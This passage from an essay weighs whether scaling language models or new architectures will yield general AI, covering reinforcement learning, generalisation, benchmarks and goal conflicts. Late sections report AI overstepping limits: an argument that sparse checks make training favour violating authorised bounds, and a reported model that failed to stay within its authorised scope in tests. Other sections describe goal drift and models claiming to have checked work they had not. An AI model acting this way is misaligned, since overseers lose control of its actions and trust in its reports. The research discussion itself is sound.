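where γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose the night desk gives the building a value of 5, closes one valve and sees that the water is still flowing, a state it values at only 2. With no reward yet and γ set to 1, the error is −3. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first estimate falls to 4.7, so closing one valve already looks slightly less promising. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described this method in the 1980s, years before researchers realised that the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

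LeCun objects that a reward is a single number and contains little information, so learning from rewards alone takes an enormous number of trials. Some trials are also too dangerous to run, such as letting the night desk learn by repeatedly cutting off a dialysis patient's water. LeCun wants most learning to come from predicting observations, with reward in a minor role. His argument is stronger than Sutton's where mistakes do serious harm, but weaker where trials are quick and safe, as in programming. Even in programming, Sutton's objection to today's language models is limited, because they already learn from whether their code passes tests. It applies mainly after release, when that learning stops.

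Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that today's models generalise much worse than people, meaning that each example helps them less when they face something new. For example, the writer of the Transformer article needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a driving licence in Florida, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes strange mistakes. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has spent years watching how objects move before her first lesson. LeCun would say that those years gave her a world model, which is his point. Sutskever's claim that models generalise worse doesn't depend on that explanation. He believes that the age of scaling has given way to another "age of research", which leaves open whether the answer is a new architecture or a better way of training the present one.

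Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, led the 2007 study of imagination in patients with amnesia. In New Delhi in February 2026, he named three gaps between current systems and general AI, according to NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums*. The first is continual learning, and the second is long-term planning, meaning coherent strategies that last years. The third is consistency, since a system that can reach gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics may still make a simple mistake when someone rephrases a question.

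LeCun shares the first two concerns, and he proposes stacked world models to address the second, but none of his modules is specifically for consistency. Hassabis's list also doesn't require giving up on language models, and someone who holds the extension view could accept every item as something to add to them. The two men's organisations also differ on world models. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for "massive generative models that simulate the world", whereas LeCun advises against using generative models for this purpose.

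### What supporters have built so far

The obvious objection to the new-architecture view is that nobody has built a system of this kind that weighs goals, imagines results and retains lessons across many domains. Systems that plan with learned world models have had narrower successes. MuZero and Dreamer have reached superhuman performance in games, and a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's video version of the design, moved unfamiliar objects on command. The robot's task was a real test of generalisation, but it involved no serious conflict between goals and required no long-term memory. Transformer says that planning by simulation is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks, and that language models may reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready.

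Supporters reply that the objection is premature. LeCun expected in 2022 that his design would take many years to work out, and Dupoux and colleagues point out that researchers are already developing parts of System M separately. They also regard recent progress in letting models adapt during use as minor variations on a rigid system. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but a weaker one of the claim that language models can't match human flexibility, because an unbuilt alternative is no evidence of what existing models can't do. If a language model with tools and notes could handle the flood and similar situations, LeCun would be wrong that a new architecture is necessary, even if his own needed far less data.

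LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, to pursue his approach. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). In its mission statement (AMI Labs, 2026), which closely follows the 2022 paper, the company promises world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and ignore unpredictable details. It also promises persistent memory.

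AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that AMI is starting with fundamental research and isn't a company that can release a product in three months. He planned to publish code as open source. But ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article from September, names AMI as an example of the field's secrecy. An undated analyst's note, Sacra's *AMI's Research-First Slows Data*, describes the company as still training its models and testing them with partners. French Tech Journal, which tracks AMI, lists a system called LeWorldModel, a JEPA that learns from pixels, but the listing alone doesn't establish that AMI built it. Meta did the V-JEPA 2 robot work before LeCun left.

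## The view that extending current methods is enough

The companies that build the leading language models mostly expect to reach general AI by improving those models, not by starting again from a design like LeCun's. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the debate about how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had dropped video generation and was concentrating on its text models. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* called this a bold claim because it treats one of the central open questions in AI research as answered. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, similarly argues that the essentials are already in place: the transformer (the network design behind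 today's language models), large-scale pretraining, and reasoning.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has held much the same view since 2017. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he still thinks seven things matter, none of which is a new architecture: computing power, the amount of data, its quality and range, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and two conditions for normalising the numbers inside the network.

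Brockman and Amodei run companies that are worth far more if they are right, so their reasons matter more than their confidence. Hassabis has a similar stake but is less sure. He said there might be "one or two missing ingredients" in a discussion at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast.

### Training on more kinds of task

Because novelty depends on past experience, one way to help a system with unfamiliar situations is to train it on a wider range of them. If the night desk's model had trained on thousands of simulated floods, some with looped pipes and some with vulnerable tenants, the caretaker's emergency would be routine for it.

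Amodei hopes for more than this. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared reinforcement learning with the early history of pretraining. The first language models learned from narrow collections of text and generalised poorly, but they improved once developers trained them on text from across the internet. Developers started reinforcement learning with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. He expects this broader training to improve generalisation again.

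Covering more situations and generalising to new ones both raise scores, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose developers train a model on 900 kinds of task and hold back another 100. If training only provides coverage, the model will improve on the 900 but not on the 100. If it improves on the 100 as well, skills are transferring. Coverage alone could still make a very useful product, but the product would fail in situations the developers had not yet covered.

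It also works best where software can check the answers. Hassabis said in the same Davos discussion that coding and mathematics are easier to automate for this reason, whereas checking a prediction about a new chemical compound may require a laboratory experiment. He thinks coming up with the right question or hypothesis is harder still. The night desk has no automatic way to check whether it gave the dialysis patient enough weight.

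### Learning inside the context window

In-context learning could handle some cases that training missed. If the night desk closes one valve and the water keeps flowing, the model can infer that the pipes form a loop and close the other valve. Amodei told Patel that models are very good at learning and adapting within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the computing needed to run them. At 30,000 tokens a day, a million tokens would last about a month and 15 million would last 500 days. Researchers dispute whether learning within a long context could replace learning on the job.

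A model can fail to learn from information in its context window. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) quotes a user who played noughts and crosses against o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The user kept winning with the same strategy, although every game o1 had lost was still in the conversation. When o1 finally played well, it conceded a game that it was one move away from winning. Newer models have since replaced o1, so this example shows how in-context learning can fail but is weak evidence of how often it fails now.

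### Tools and files for what the weights lack

Sotala also gave several models a sliding puzzle. Six named pieces sit on a three-by-three grid with three empty squares, and the model must reach a target arrangement in the fewest moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves and lost track of pieces, but wrote that it had checked its work several times. GPT-4.5 presented a 30-move answer as the shortest possible.

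The right answer is 15. To reach their targets, the pieces have to travel at least

2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15 squares,

so no solution can be shorter, and an online solver found one of exactly that length. Claude found it too, once Sotala first asked how one would solve such puzzles in general. It described a search algorithm, then wrote and ran the code. Readers of his essay reported that o1 and o3 wrote search code without that hint.

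People who hold the extension view would count this as a success. The model couldn't reliably keep track of the board, but a short program could, just as a file could hold the information about the valves until the next flood. Seth Herd, who writes about adding memory and other components to language models, replied to Sotala that people have all the same weaknesses and overcome them by thinking carefully and remembering their conclusions. He thinks language models can do the same with add-on memory and more training in reasoning, without any breakthrough. Sotala agrees that such systems might reach general AI, but expects them to need at least a few breakthroughs first.

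A tool helps only if the model realises it needs one. Claude 3.7 knew the right algorithm from the start but still tried to solve the puzzle by pushing pieces around. Sotala considers this a common kind of failure.

### Learning differently from people

Amodei accepts that people see far fewer words than the trillions that models train on. He calls this a puzzle but doubts that it matters. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a model starts from scratch while a baby starts with a brain shaped by evolution. He places in-context learning between people's short-term and long-term learning. On this view, as for Burnell and colleagues, the fair test is what the finished system can do, and there is little sense in requiring each stage of its training to resemble a stage of human life.

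A weakness of the comparison with evolution is that evolution gave the caretaker a brain that can learn a new job in a few weeks from a few examples, not knowledge about valves. Amodei's analogy justifies the enormous resources used in pretraining only if the resulting model can also learn that quickly. His case therefore depends heavily on how good in-context learning becomes.

### How fast the scores have risen

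Supporters can point to a long run of improvement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete, where length means the time a skilled person would need. It fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the length of the task and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon.

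| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 5% (best score, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

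*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. METR later corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered recent values by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success.

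METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks are too short for the best models, which makes measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, and nobody can tell from it whether the trend has sped up or slowed down.

The mathematics and games rows also need caveats. The mathematics figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and the later score is on a corrected set of 43 problems, not the original 50. For the games, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The size of that gap supports the argument about tools.

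A long time horizon is also less impressive than it sounds. If β were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks, but it would reach 98% only on tasks of about 20 minutes. METR's tasks are mostly software work with a clear goal and automatic scoring. They don't require the model to weigh conflicting goals, such as choosing between a patient and a building, and a 16-hour task is too short to test whether the model would remember a lesson a month later.

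Small gains in reliability can make a large difference. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* (2024) reports an argument by the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken that models fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 15 steps only 46% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 86% of the time. This could explain why the programmer Simon Willison (2026) felt that the models of late 2025 had improved only incrementally, yet a set of much harder coding problems had suddenly become solvable.

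### Simple tasks that training missed

Sotala's examples are a problem for the extension view because many of them involve short, easy tasks, which models should do well on if errors simply accumulate. When he told models to ask exactly one question at a time while coaching, they asked several. When he asked Claude to write a character aged two or three, it later judged that the character thought like a child aged four to seven. In another story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, then later in the scene touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket.

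Sotala grants that a little extra training would fix any of these mistakes, but he worries that the models needed it. They had already read a vast number of stories, and if those didn't teach them that an object stays with the jacket it is in, he doubts that they could cope with real novelty. He suspects that they retrieve a familiar template and fill in the details without checking that the template fits. *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers* (2025) likens this to sleepwalking. In the night desk example, the template might be to close the main valve when there is a leak, and the man on dialysis would be the detail that didn't fit.

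He also says that later models' success on his examples would be no evidence of progress towards general AI, because developers might have trained the models on those examples. That is reasonable, but it means the list can't settle the question either way. A fair test would need simple tasks that are new each time. Sotala says he would change his mind if generalisation again improved with model size at the rate it used to.

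Sotala was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. Then a reader argued that long training in reasoning could give models feedback they had lacked. While replying, Sotala thought of several ways developers could teach models to check their own work, and he lowered his confidence to 30% at most. Nobody seems to have published a retest of his full list on 2026 models, so it isn't known which of his examples they would still fail.

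Other evidence from 2026 is mixed, even for a single model. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote, in a note that Willison quotes, that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. The model couldn't have copied a published solution, although its training data may have included similar methods. But in *Opus 4.6’s Simple Reasoning Errors in the Wild*, Fu describes the same model making mistakes that a good high school student would spot immediately. Fu noticed them over about a week of ordinary use, which is too little to estimate an error rate. A person who could solve Knuth's problem would rarely make such mistakes, but the model's success on hard problems doesn't guarantee success on easy ones.

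In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) test this more systematically by varying simple problems in ways that shouldn't matter. In one problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Yet success rates varied widely when only the numbers changed. The models they tested are older than Opus 4.6, but their method avoids the main weakness of Sotala's list, since testers can keep producing new variations.

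Some failures have mundane explanations. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises a paper that found models collapsing on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Moving n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model that stops before writing them all out may still have learned the method. The failure on Sotala's sliding puzzle may also be partly due to its format. One reader who tried to solve it using only written text kept losing track of the pieces and was only 80% sure of the final answer, which was correct. This doesn't explain the failures with the jacket or the coaching instructions, though.

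Failures that look fundamental can also disappear quickly. In 2024, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cited language models' near-total failure on block-stacking puzzles with disguised wording as the strongest evidence that scaling wouldn't produce general reasoning. An update four months later reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did much better on both the plain and the disguised versions. Transfer therefore seems to be improving, but Sotala's argument is still a reason not to assume that it will become as good as a person's.

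### What more reinforcement learning would cost

The worse skills transfer, the more situations developers have to cover one by one. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this would soon become unaffordable. By his calculation, repeating the increase developers have already made in reinforcement learning for language models would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world now generates in a year. If the first increase had been a thousandfold, for example, a second would bring the total to a million times the original amount.

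Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute partly because, as LeCun says, a reward contains so little information. A model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score, whereas a pretraining passage of that length provides about 10,000 predictions to correct. The early gains required little extra compute mainly because developers had started with so little reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning uses 1, multiplying the reinforcement learning by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100, the same step raises the total from 200 to 1,100.

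One reply is that Ord's figure applies to present methods. Better methods or better-chosen tasks could teach more for the same computing, and AI systems may help find them. Another is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use abilities from pretraining more reliably, so it doesn't have to teach each skill from scratch. A model could also generate its own practice tasks when it meets an unfamiliar subject, so developers wouldn't have to cover everything in advance. Amodei's answer, that broad enough training will generalise, is weaker here because it assumes the transfer that Sotala doubts.

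An Epoch AI data insight (September 2026) found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Rising costs had not obviously slowed the best models by then. But Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, so it is too early to say that he is wrong.

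His estimate is a stronger objection to relying on reinforcement learning alone than to the view that extending current methods is enough. If the night desk's model can work out the pipe layout from what happens when it closes a valve, or write a program to find the right pair, it doesn't need to have trained on every building.

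## Choosing between conflicting goals

A language model that closes one valve and sees the water still flowing can infer that the pipes form a loop. But it can't work out from what it sees in the basement how much a man's dialysis matters compared with the wiring. It has to get that from its training, its instructions, or a judgement about what the people affected would want. Reinforcement learning combines all such considerations into a single score, and researchers disagree about whether a single score is enough to learn from.

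### What a single score can teach

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward in a complicated environment. A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger still needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead its rivals about the hiding places. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because it would go hungry without them.

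A relevant example is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go. Its reward was 0 until the end of each game, then +1 for a win. From this it learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence, trade-offs that nobody had satisfactorily formalised before. A single score can therefore produce behaviour that looks much like choosing between conflicting goals.

In Go, though, attack and defence both serve the same goal, which is winning. If a player gives up too much territory for an attack, the mistake shows up as a lower chance of winning. The caretaker can't judge from a final result whether she gave the patient too much weight, unless somebody first decides how to score the night.

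Silver and colleagues distinguish their claim from the older reward hypothesis, that rewards can represent every goal. They suggest that even an odd reward could produce general intelligence. An agent that earned a point for each round pebble it collected might learn to drive, understand tides, found a pebble company and persuade people to help. It would have to be very good at trading off subgoals, but it would give no weight to a dialysis patient unless he could help it find pebbles. The reward hypothesis therefore matters more for the caretaker's problem.

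### Three policies and two goals

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to treating reward as a scalar, or single number. They want agents to learn from a vector, a list with one number for each goal. Silver and colleagues had written that a single number can represent weighted combinations of goals. Vamplew and colleagues reply that adding up weighted goals can rule out some good compromises.

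Suppose the night desk can follow one of three policies, and each gets two scores out of 10, one for how well it protects the patient (x) and one for how well it protects the building (y). A weighted sum gives the patient's score a weight w between 0 and 1 and the building's score a weight of 1 − w.

| Policy | x | y | Weighted sum, wx + (1 − w)y | Smaller score, min(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
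| Leave the water on until the treatment ends | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Shut the main valve at once | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Ring the patient, end the session early, then shut it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first policy scores at least 5 when w is 0.5 or more, and the second scores more than 5 when w is lower. The compromise always scores 4, so no fixed weighting will pick it, even though many people would call it the only acceptable choice. LeCun's cost module, which adds up weighted costs, would have the same problem with these scores unless each cost rose faster as the harm got worse.

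Maximizing the smaller of the two scores, min(x, y), gives the compromise, and min(x, y) is also a single number. The example therefore rules out linear weighting but not other single-number objectives. An engineer could deliver the reward step by step, as reinforcement learning usually requires, by rewarding each increase in the smaller score. If the patient's running total is 3 and the building's is 2, the next point for the building earns a reward of 1 and the next point for the patient earns nothing. Over a whole night, these rewards add up to the final value of min(x, y). The agent needs both running totals as input to tell which goal is behind.

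If the night desk tosses a coin each night to choose between the first two policies, it averages 5 for the patient and 5 for the building, which beats the compromise on both goals. Yet on any single night, one goal gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Whoever designs the reward has to decide whether to take the smaller score each night and then average, which gives the coin toss 0, or to average each goal's scores first and then take the smaller average, which gives it 5. Averaging first makes sense for two tenants who can take turns using the same parking space, but not for a patient who may not survive the first bad night.

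Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no single number can represent a strict order of priority, in which the slightest gain on the first goal outweighs any gain on the second. That is true for goals that vary continuously, but if the two goals have whole-number scores x and y from 0 to 10, 11x + y works, because one more point of x adds 11 and y can add at most 10. People rarely want strict priority, though. For example, a night desk that gave the patient strict priority would let the building burn if that spared him a small discomfort.

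### When the balance has to change

Vamplew and colleagues' stronger argument is about changing priorities. Suppose the night desk has learned only from the sum of the two scores and has recorded that one policy earned 8. That could mean 4 for each goal, or 8 for the patient and 0 for the building. If the owner now says that neither goal may fall below 4, the night desk has no record of which policies qualify and must learn again by trial and error. If it had recorded a separate score for each goal, it could look up the qualifying policies and switch at once. Vamplew and colleagues favour agents that go further and learn good policies in advance for many possible balances between the goals.

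Goal arbitration includes adjusting the balance between goals as circumstances change, so this argument concerns a central part of the ability. It applies less neatly to language models. Developers score each attempt with one number, but the model also receives instructions that describe what matters in that case. A model trained on many different priorities may be able to follow a new one in its instructions, but testing is needed to find out whether it does so reliably.

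Separate records also make it easier to notice an unfamiliar conflict. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. An agent that tracks these goals separately could detect that it has no information about which trade-off people would want, then ask someone or shut down safely. An agent that tracks only a total has less information for detecting the problem, and afterwards it can report only that its action had the highest expected score.

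Vamplew and colleagues use evidence from biology to argue that single-goal accounts are limited. People and animals have many drives, and these run on different timescales. Pain needs a response now, while hunger can wait for hours or even days. A region at the front of the brain may represent different rewards in something like a common currency, but the value of each reward depends on the animal's state, so food is worth more to a hungry animal. Silver and colleagues could answer that a single number can also depend on the animal's state, to any degree.

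Vamplew and colleagues also concede that evolution, which selects only for reproduction, produced creatures with hunger, thirst and a sense of fairness. An artificial agent that started with one reward might likewise develop several internal ones. They argue, however, that the agent would have to modify its own structure to do so, and that engineers would do better to build in the separate goals from the start. This is sensible engineering advice, but in making this argument they give up the claim that a single external reward could never be enough.

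### One learner for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether keeping goals separate during learning helps. Their agent lived on a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had four internal levels, comparable to food and water, which all started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Standing near a resource raised the matching level while the others slowly fell, so the agent had to keep moving. It saw only the squares around it and had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

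The researchers compared two designs with the same number of adjustable weights, about 1.09 million. One was a single network that learned from a combined reward. The other had four smaller networks, each rewarded for meeting only one need. Each of the four rated every possible move, and the agent took the move with the highest total rating. For example, if the food network rated north at 3 and south at 1, and the water network rated them at 0 and 4, the totals would be 3 for north and 5 for south, so the agent would go south.

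The combined reward was not a simple sum. At each step the single network earned the drop in

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴),

where each d is the distance of one level from its target. If two levels are off by 3 and 1 and the other two are on target, D is about 9.06. Cutting the 3 to 2 earns about 4.93, while cutting the 1 to 0 earns about 0.06. The formula strongly favours whichever need is furthest behind, much as min(x, y) does. The single network did learn to keep all four levels close to their targets, which is more evidence that one well-chosen number can teach an agent to balance its needs.

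The single network, however, did better the longer the researchers made it start with random moves. The four separate networks did as well as the best single ones even when they made almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues think this is because different needs control the agent at different times. When the agent goes looking for water, the food network learns from places it would not have chosen.

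Halfway through each agent's life, the researchers fixed one of its four levels at 20, a value neither design had encountered before. The agent with separate networks kept its other three levels steady, while the agent with a single network lost control of its other three and showed no clear recovery.

Some of that difference may come from the reward formula. A level stuck at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, which is far larger than the other terms under the square root. Closing a gap of 1 in another need would normally earn a reward of 1 if the rest were on target, but with one level stuck, it earns about 0.002. The single network therefore received almost no reward for meeting the other needs, whereas each separate network's reward stayed the same. A different combined reward might have worked better, but this is still a fair example of how a single score can fail when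 something unexpected happens to one of the goals it combines.

A longer study by the same group, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), simulated agents in a variety of environments. Agents with separate learners coped better with changing conditions and also coped well as the number of needs increased. Both studies fit the idea that goals should stay separate until the moment of choice. The agents chose by adding up the ratings, so the studies don't show that the final choice needs anything more than addition. The agents also didn't face a need that nobody had listed, as the caretaker did when the phone call about home dialysis came.

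### When written principles collide

Language models don't have a separate network for each goal. Developers guide a model's training with documents, called model specifications or constitutions, that describe how they want it to behave. The principles in these documents conflict, as a caretaker's duties do.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts on a large scale. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write a request for each pair that set the two values against each other. They then added versions in which the user already favored one of the two values. In one request, a user with half an hour before a board meeting wants a punchy paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the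 cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A language model then rated how far each answer favoured each value, from 0 (strongly against) to 6 (strongly for). More than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests produced a large disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of them.

Models can disagree without any of them being wrong. Two thoughtful people might also give the user with the board meeting different answers, and the researchers didn't put the requests to people. They did check whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models under test, judged compliance by majority vote. In a random sample of the requests, all five models complied 76.1% of the time and all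 five fell short 1.1% of the time. On requests where the five disagreed strongly, those figures were 17.9% and 5.1%.

Zhang and colleagues read through cases where five different answers all broke the rules, and found principles that directly contradicted each other, so no answer could have satisfied both. The judges also disagreed about some answers. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time, and their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the apparent failures therefore reflect flaws in the instructions more than the models' ability to weigh goals. A caretaker with a contradictory handbook would also break one of its rules, though people might expect her to break the less important one and explain why.

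The models' preferences varied by company on most values. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and the OpenAI models and Grok favoured efficiency. All these large language models learned to predict text in broadly the same way, so the pattern suggests that each company's later training considerably affects how its models weigh these values.

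### Instructions with a stated priority

A conflict should be easier to resolve if somebody has already said which goal takes priority. Chatbots normally receive a system message from the developer, which sets general rules, and then messages from users. OpenAI's 2024 specification gives the developer's instructions precedence over users' instructions.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow this order. The researchers combined 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to write at least 10 sentences and to write fewer than 5. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, for a total of 1,200 cases. Software could check every answer. In some runs, they also wrote in the system message that the model must always follow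 the instruction given there.

| Model | Follows the instruction when there is no conflict (simple wording) | Obeys the system message in a conflict (average of all set-ups) | Obeys it when the message insists (simple wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 86.4% | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Llama-8B | 80.3% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama-70B | 89.9% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 29.9% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 45.8% | 49.4% |
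| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 40.8% | 63.8% |

The models could write fewer than five sentences or more than ten, so their difficulty was in choosing between the two. Bigger models weren't reliably better, as GPT-4o mini's average shows. The models also tended strongly to follow certain instructions over others, whichever message contained them.

The models usually didn't mention the conflict. With the plain set-up, the share of answers that mentioned it ranged from 0.1% for Qwen to 20.3% for Llama-70B. Mentioning the conflict didn't guarantee a good decision. When GPT-4o mentioned it, it obeyed the system message 47.9% of the time and satisfied neither instruction 51.4% of the time.

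The scoring was strict, so if one message asked for English only and the other for French only, an answer in both languages counted as following neither. Such an answer is a mistake under the rule that the developer comes first, but a system might give it if it had learned to partly satisfy everyone. That approach is often right when two people's wishes conflict and nobody has ranked them.

Geng and colleagues found that better prompts and further training brought modest improvements. They conclude that reliable priorities will need deeper changes to the models' architecture, but their results don't establish this, because they did only a little training and more might help further. Their test does show that models of that generation didn't reliably follow a simple ranking, even one their makers had published.

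### Losing the balance over a long run

In a chat, a model settles a conflict in one answer, but the night desk would have to balance its goals for hours. Two studies from 2025 looked at longer periods. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues gave language models simple simulations in which they had to hold a quantity near a target or look after several goals at once. The models seemed to understand the task and often did well at first. In some runs, they then started to maximise one quantity without limit, neglected the others and seldom recovered, though the same models kept the balance to the end in other runs.

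The other study, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, gave each model a goal in its system message and then put it in situations that pushed it towards a competing one. Every model drifted to some extent, though the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software around it, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the context, which is a plausible cause. For example, a night desk that has spent six hours saving water, with a record of every decision in front of it, may keep saving water when it should prioritise the patient.

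Both results suggest that the length of a run matters as well as the difficulty of each decision. Simulated businesses run even longer, and they test the effect of run length along with planning and memory.

These language models all date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often today's models get such conflicts wrong. The test designs will stay useful for longer, and repeating the tests on the leading models of 2026 would be very informative.

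### Inability or lopsided training

Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, which they call its propensities. Their ten-part profile measures only what it can do. A model could score well on executive functions and still neglect one of its goals in practice if its training rewarded the other too strongly.

That can happen even when developers care a great deal about the neglected goal. Suppose a model gets 1 point in training for finishing a task and loses 5 points when developers catch it going beyond what it was allowed to do. If their checks catch only 1 violation in 20, the expected penalty is 0.25 points. Training will then favour any violation that raises the chance of finishing by more than 25 percentage points. Because software can check code more easily than respect for limits, errors of this kind would tend to favour finishing the task over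 staying within bounds.

This may also matter for the most capable systems. Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was shelving the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

Several findings fit lopsided training. The models' priorities differed by company. The models in *BioBlue* leaned towards maximising one thing, whereas a system that couldn't balance goals might be expected to make mistakes in every direction. The same models sometimes kept the balance for a whole run, so they had the ability at least some of the time.

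Other findings are harder to explain that way. GPT-4o often pointed out the conflict between two instructions and then followed neither, which probably served no goal that training had rewarded. When a model drifts from its goal as the context fills up, that looks more like losing track of the goal than having the wrong one. A model may also weigh two goals well but fail with six, just as a person can follow one conversation but not several at once.

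If lopsided reward is the cause, better scoring should fix the problem, and the extension view of deep learning faces few difficulties beyond the cost. If models can't weigh unfamiliar goals however they are scored, the case for a new architecture or added symbols is much stronger.

### A test that could tell them apart

Testers could begin with the easier step of asking a model about a conflict before making it act on one. They would describe the leak, the patient and the switchgear and ask what the person in charge would want. Later, they would give the same model a task in a simulation that includes the same conflict without pointing it out. If the model answered the question well and then ignored the patient, it evidently knew the right balance but may have lost track of him while working on the task. Some runs should therefore include a reminder just before the decision. If the model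 still neglects the patient, the cause is more likely to be wrong priorities than poor memory.

A training experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could make three copies of one model and give them equal amounts of reinforcement learning on the same conflicts, such as speed against accuracy in a report, or one customer's deadline against another's. They would reward the first copy mainly for one goal and the second mainly for the other. The third copy's reward would be the lower of its two scores in each episode, so that it could not do well by favouring one goal in some episodes and the other in the rest. The researchers would then test all three on kinds of conflict that none had practised, including the flood.

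| Copy | If lopsided reward is the cause | If inability is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward favours the first goal | Neglects the second goal, even in new conflicts | Errors in new conflicts show no steady direction |
| Reward favours the second goal | Neglects the first goal, even in new conflicts | Errors in new conflicts show no steady direction |
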